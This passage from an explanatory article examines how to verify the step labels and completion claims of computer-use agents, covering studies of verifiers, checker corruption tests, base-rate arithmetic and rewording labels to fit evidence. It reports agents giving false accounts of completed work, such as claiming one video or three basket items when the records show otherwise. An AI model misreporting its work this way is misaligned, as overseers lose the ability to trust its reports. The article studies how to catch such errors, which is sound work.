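3. It marks a requirement as met if one read of persistent state, such as a file or a database row, confirms it. It marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate probes refute it. Otherwise the requirement is unknown.
4. It returns "success" if every mandatory requirement is met, "fail" if any is unmet, and abstains otherwise.

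A view of the current screen can support other evidence, but it can't confirm on its own that a requirement was met, because what it shows may disappear when the program closes. The agent's own message, which is asserted evidence, can't confirm this either.

Refuting a step label takes more evidence than confirming it, because a check can miss something that exists. The program may have saved the file under another valid name, or the checker may have queried the wrong table. Finding the right content in persistent storage leaves less room for such errors. For the March invoice, a listing of Documents without the PDF would be one piece of evidence against the label. A second could come from the invoicing program's own table, if invoice 205 is still marked "draft".

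A second probe adds evidence only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If both read the same outdated copy of a folder, they will return the same wrong result.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged each run from the instruction and the final screenshot. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier accepted as successful.

| Tasks | False positives, model judge | False positives, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
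|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktops) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80 percent of the agents' false reports of completion. In one case, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. The model judge and an automatically written checking script both accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the three clips in the phone's media store.

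The false-positive rates count an abstention as a rejection, so part of the improvement comes from abstaining. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA accepted three of only about 40 failed runs and the judge accepted six, a difference that chance could explain. The OSWorld difference is more reliable. About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives there were runs that the benchmark's checker had wrongly marked as failures, so VeriCUA's true false-positive rate is probably lower than 13.9 percent.

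Access to stored data made abstentions much rarer. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45 percent of runs when it could use only the screen and on 82 percent when it could also read files and databases. It produced three false positives in each case. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or application database.

The same study measured the effect of forcing a verdict. The researchers combined several passes of the verifier on a set of phone runs chosen partly because they were hard to judge. A combination that abstained when the passes disagreed wrongly failed two successful runs, while a majority vote that counted abstentions as failures wrongly failed about 20.

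One pass took about 97 seconds and 39,200 tokens per run in an early AndroidWorld test. That is reasonable for checking a payment, but a lot for checking each of 40 labels in a log.

### Judging from recordings

Many checkers can't inspect the machine because only the recording is left. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase published in April. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. This keeps a brief error message midway through a long run from getting lost among hundreds of images.

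The verifier scores process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. This matches the difference between labels that describe attempts and labels that describe effects. The verifier also searches separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

People labelled two sets of web-task runs, one with 140 runs and the other with 106. The Universal Verifier accepted 1 percent of the failed runs in the first set and 8 percent in the second. WebVoyager, an older judge, accepted 45 and 60 percent, or 10 and 28 percent when it used the same model as the Universal Verifier. But the Universal Verifier also rejected 32 and 31 percent of the runs that people considered successful. Its outcome score has no verdict between success and failure, so it may have rejected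 some of those runs because the recording didn't show enough.

Human judgements are also imperfect. On the smaller set, the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Many had probably overlooked a real fault, though some may just have found the explanation persuasive. Confident wording similarly biases model judges.

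### Testing the checker with a known error

Programs that inspect files avoid some of these problems but have others. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested such programs at Scale AI, a company that produces training data for agents. Coding models wrote 603 checkers, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. The researchers then took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 checkers gave the corrupted document a failing grade, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it lowered the total score by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent because they averaged it with many correct details.

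If one part of a label is contradicted, the whole label is contradicted, so the results for its parts should not be averaged. For example, an invoice with the right customer, date and layout but the wrong total is not the March invoice. Shi and colleagues recommend strict requirements for core facts like the total, which has the same effect.

They also criticise checkers for being too rigid. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that schedules a meeting correctly but with a small difference in formatting or timing can score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. A step label would have the same problem if its postcondition required the exact file name when the label mentions only the folder.

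Model judges also did badly, but made different errors. One judge received the text of a financial memo without its charts and gave credit for the charts anyway, even though its output included the words "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Another judge scored three identical copies of one output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Scale has a commercial interest in better checkers, but the corruption test is easy to repeat. Before relying on a checker, someone can change the total in a copy of invoice-march.pdf and see whether the verdict changes.

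### Why the rates don't transfer to labels

All of these systems judge whole tasks or complete operations, so their error rates for step labels are unknown. A step label involves fewer claims to check than a task does, but a later step may have overwritten what the label describes, whereas the final state is still available to a task verifier.

The closest measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who scored single claims such as "the phone shows the payment page". Their system accepted 30 of 80 claims, and 27 of those acceptances were correct. It also returned "uncertain" for all seven claims that reviewers considered uncertain. But of the 53 claims that did not warrant acceptance, 44 involved a device problem that had blocked the test and only two were plainly false, so the study provides little evidence of how often the system would accept a false label.

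Liu and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, which supports leaving part of the work to ordinary code. A model had to use records with reused identifiers to decide whether payments had succeeded, so it first had to work out which records belonged together. It wrongly accepted 160 of 1,532 claims. When a program matched the records first and the model only judged them, the model wrongly accepted five.

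### A worked example with 1,000 labels

Even when a checker's error rates are known, what a verdict means depends on how common false labels are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are false. A checker with two verdicts accepts 90 percent of the true labels and 14 percent of the false ones.

| | True labels | False labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 810 | 14 | 824 |
| Flagged | 90 | 86 | 176 |
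| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 824 accepted labels, 14 (1.7 percent) are false, compared with 10 percent of all labels before the check. But 90 of the 176 flagged labels (51 percent) are true. A user who redid every flagged step would repeat 90 actions that had already worked, and some of those could be payments.

If only 10 of the 1,000 labels were false, the same checker would flag 99 true labels and about 9 false ones, so 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct changes with the mix of cases, while its accuracy within each class does not. If a developer reports only that "95 percent of accepted labels were true," users cannot apply that figure to another log.

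A third verdict makes the flags more useful. Suppose the checker marks a label as contradicted only when there is direct evidence against it, and this splits the 176 flagged labels as follows.

| | True labels | False labels | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 10 | 56 | 15% |
| Undetermined | 80 | 30 | 73% |

The split is invented, but it shows why the two groups need different responses. The user should probably repair the contradicted steps, and recheck the undetermined ones before changing them.

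The same arithmetic can run backwards to estimate how many labels in a log are true. The checker accepted 82.4 percent, which is lower than the real figure of 90 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge's raw acceptance rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If $p$ is the share of labels accepted, $a$ the share of true labels accepted and $b$ the share of false labels accepted, the estimated share of true labels is

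$$\frac{p - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.824 - 0.14}{0.90 - 0.14} = 0.90.$$

Someone has to review a sample by hand to find $a$ and $b$. If the two are close, the checker hardly distinguishes true labels from false ones, and a small error in $a$ or $b$ can greatly change the estimate.

### Rewording a label to fit its evidence

A checker can rewrite an undetermined label instead of attaching a warning to it. The checker keeps the parts that the evidence supports, replaces each unsupported part with the strongest claim the evidence allows, and notes anything still unknown that a reader would otherwise assume.

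| Original label | Evidence | Reworded label |
|---|---|---|
| "Emailed the invoice to the accountant" | A click in the log and a copy in the Sent folder, but nothing from the accountant's server | "Clicked Send; the provider accepted the message; delivery not confirmed" |
| "Reviewed all 40 contracts" | Tool output with the full text of 31 contracts and the first page of 9 | "Received the full text of 31 contracts and the first page of 9" |
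| "Fixed the layout" | The left margin went from 1 cm to 2 cm | "Widened the left margin to 2 cm" |
| "Cancelled the subscription" | A reply that the service had received the request, and an account still active at 10:06 | "Requested cancellation; account still active at 10:06" |
| "Marked invoice 4711 as paid" | The new status and an extra row in the notifications table | "Marked invoice 4711 as paid; this also created a notification" |

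If a model writes the new label, it can introduce a new error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses a check that would help catch such errors. A separate model call receives only one claim and the exact source material it cites, and judges whether that material fully supports the claim, without assumptions or overstatement. For the first row, a copy in the Sent folder would not support the word "delivered".

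When the recorded changes contradict a label, the checker should correct the label rather than soften it. If the only new file is February's invoice, the label should read "Saved the February invoice to Documents instead of the March one". Changing it to "March invoice not confirmed" would hide an error the checker had already found.

### The burden on readers

One objection to careful labels is that they bring back the work labels are meant to save, since people read labels to avoid reading the log. "Emailed the invoice to the accountant" has six words, and its replacement has ten. If abstention rates for labels were like VeriCUA's for tasks, a 40-label log would also contain between 7 and 12 undetermined verdicts, which many users would soon learn to skip.

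Research on how people read these records supports the objection. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on helping people check web agents, notes that full execution logs can overwhelm users because they show every detour and failed attempt. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which developers said they spot-check an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking a computer-use agent. In the first, participants found the agent's list of steps long and repetitive, and still missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

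That participant's problem was a false label. "Two items in the basket" would have been just as short and would have exposed the mistake. Rewording also shortens some labels or leaves them about the same length, as with the margin. Extra words are mostly needed for remote and delayed effects, where the user may have to act.

A checker can limit the burden further by leaving supported labels alone and grouping trivial uncertainties, such as whether a program updated its list of recent files. It should show the full wording for payments, deletions and messages to other people. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which effects are important, and a user may disagree.

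In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right than participants with the older display. These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants, and none of the three studies tested reworded labels. Still, the results suggest that if a label is marked "supported", a reader may think the whole task went well, when the mark covers only what the label claims.
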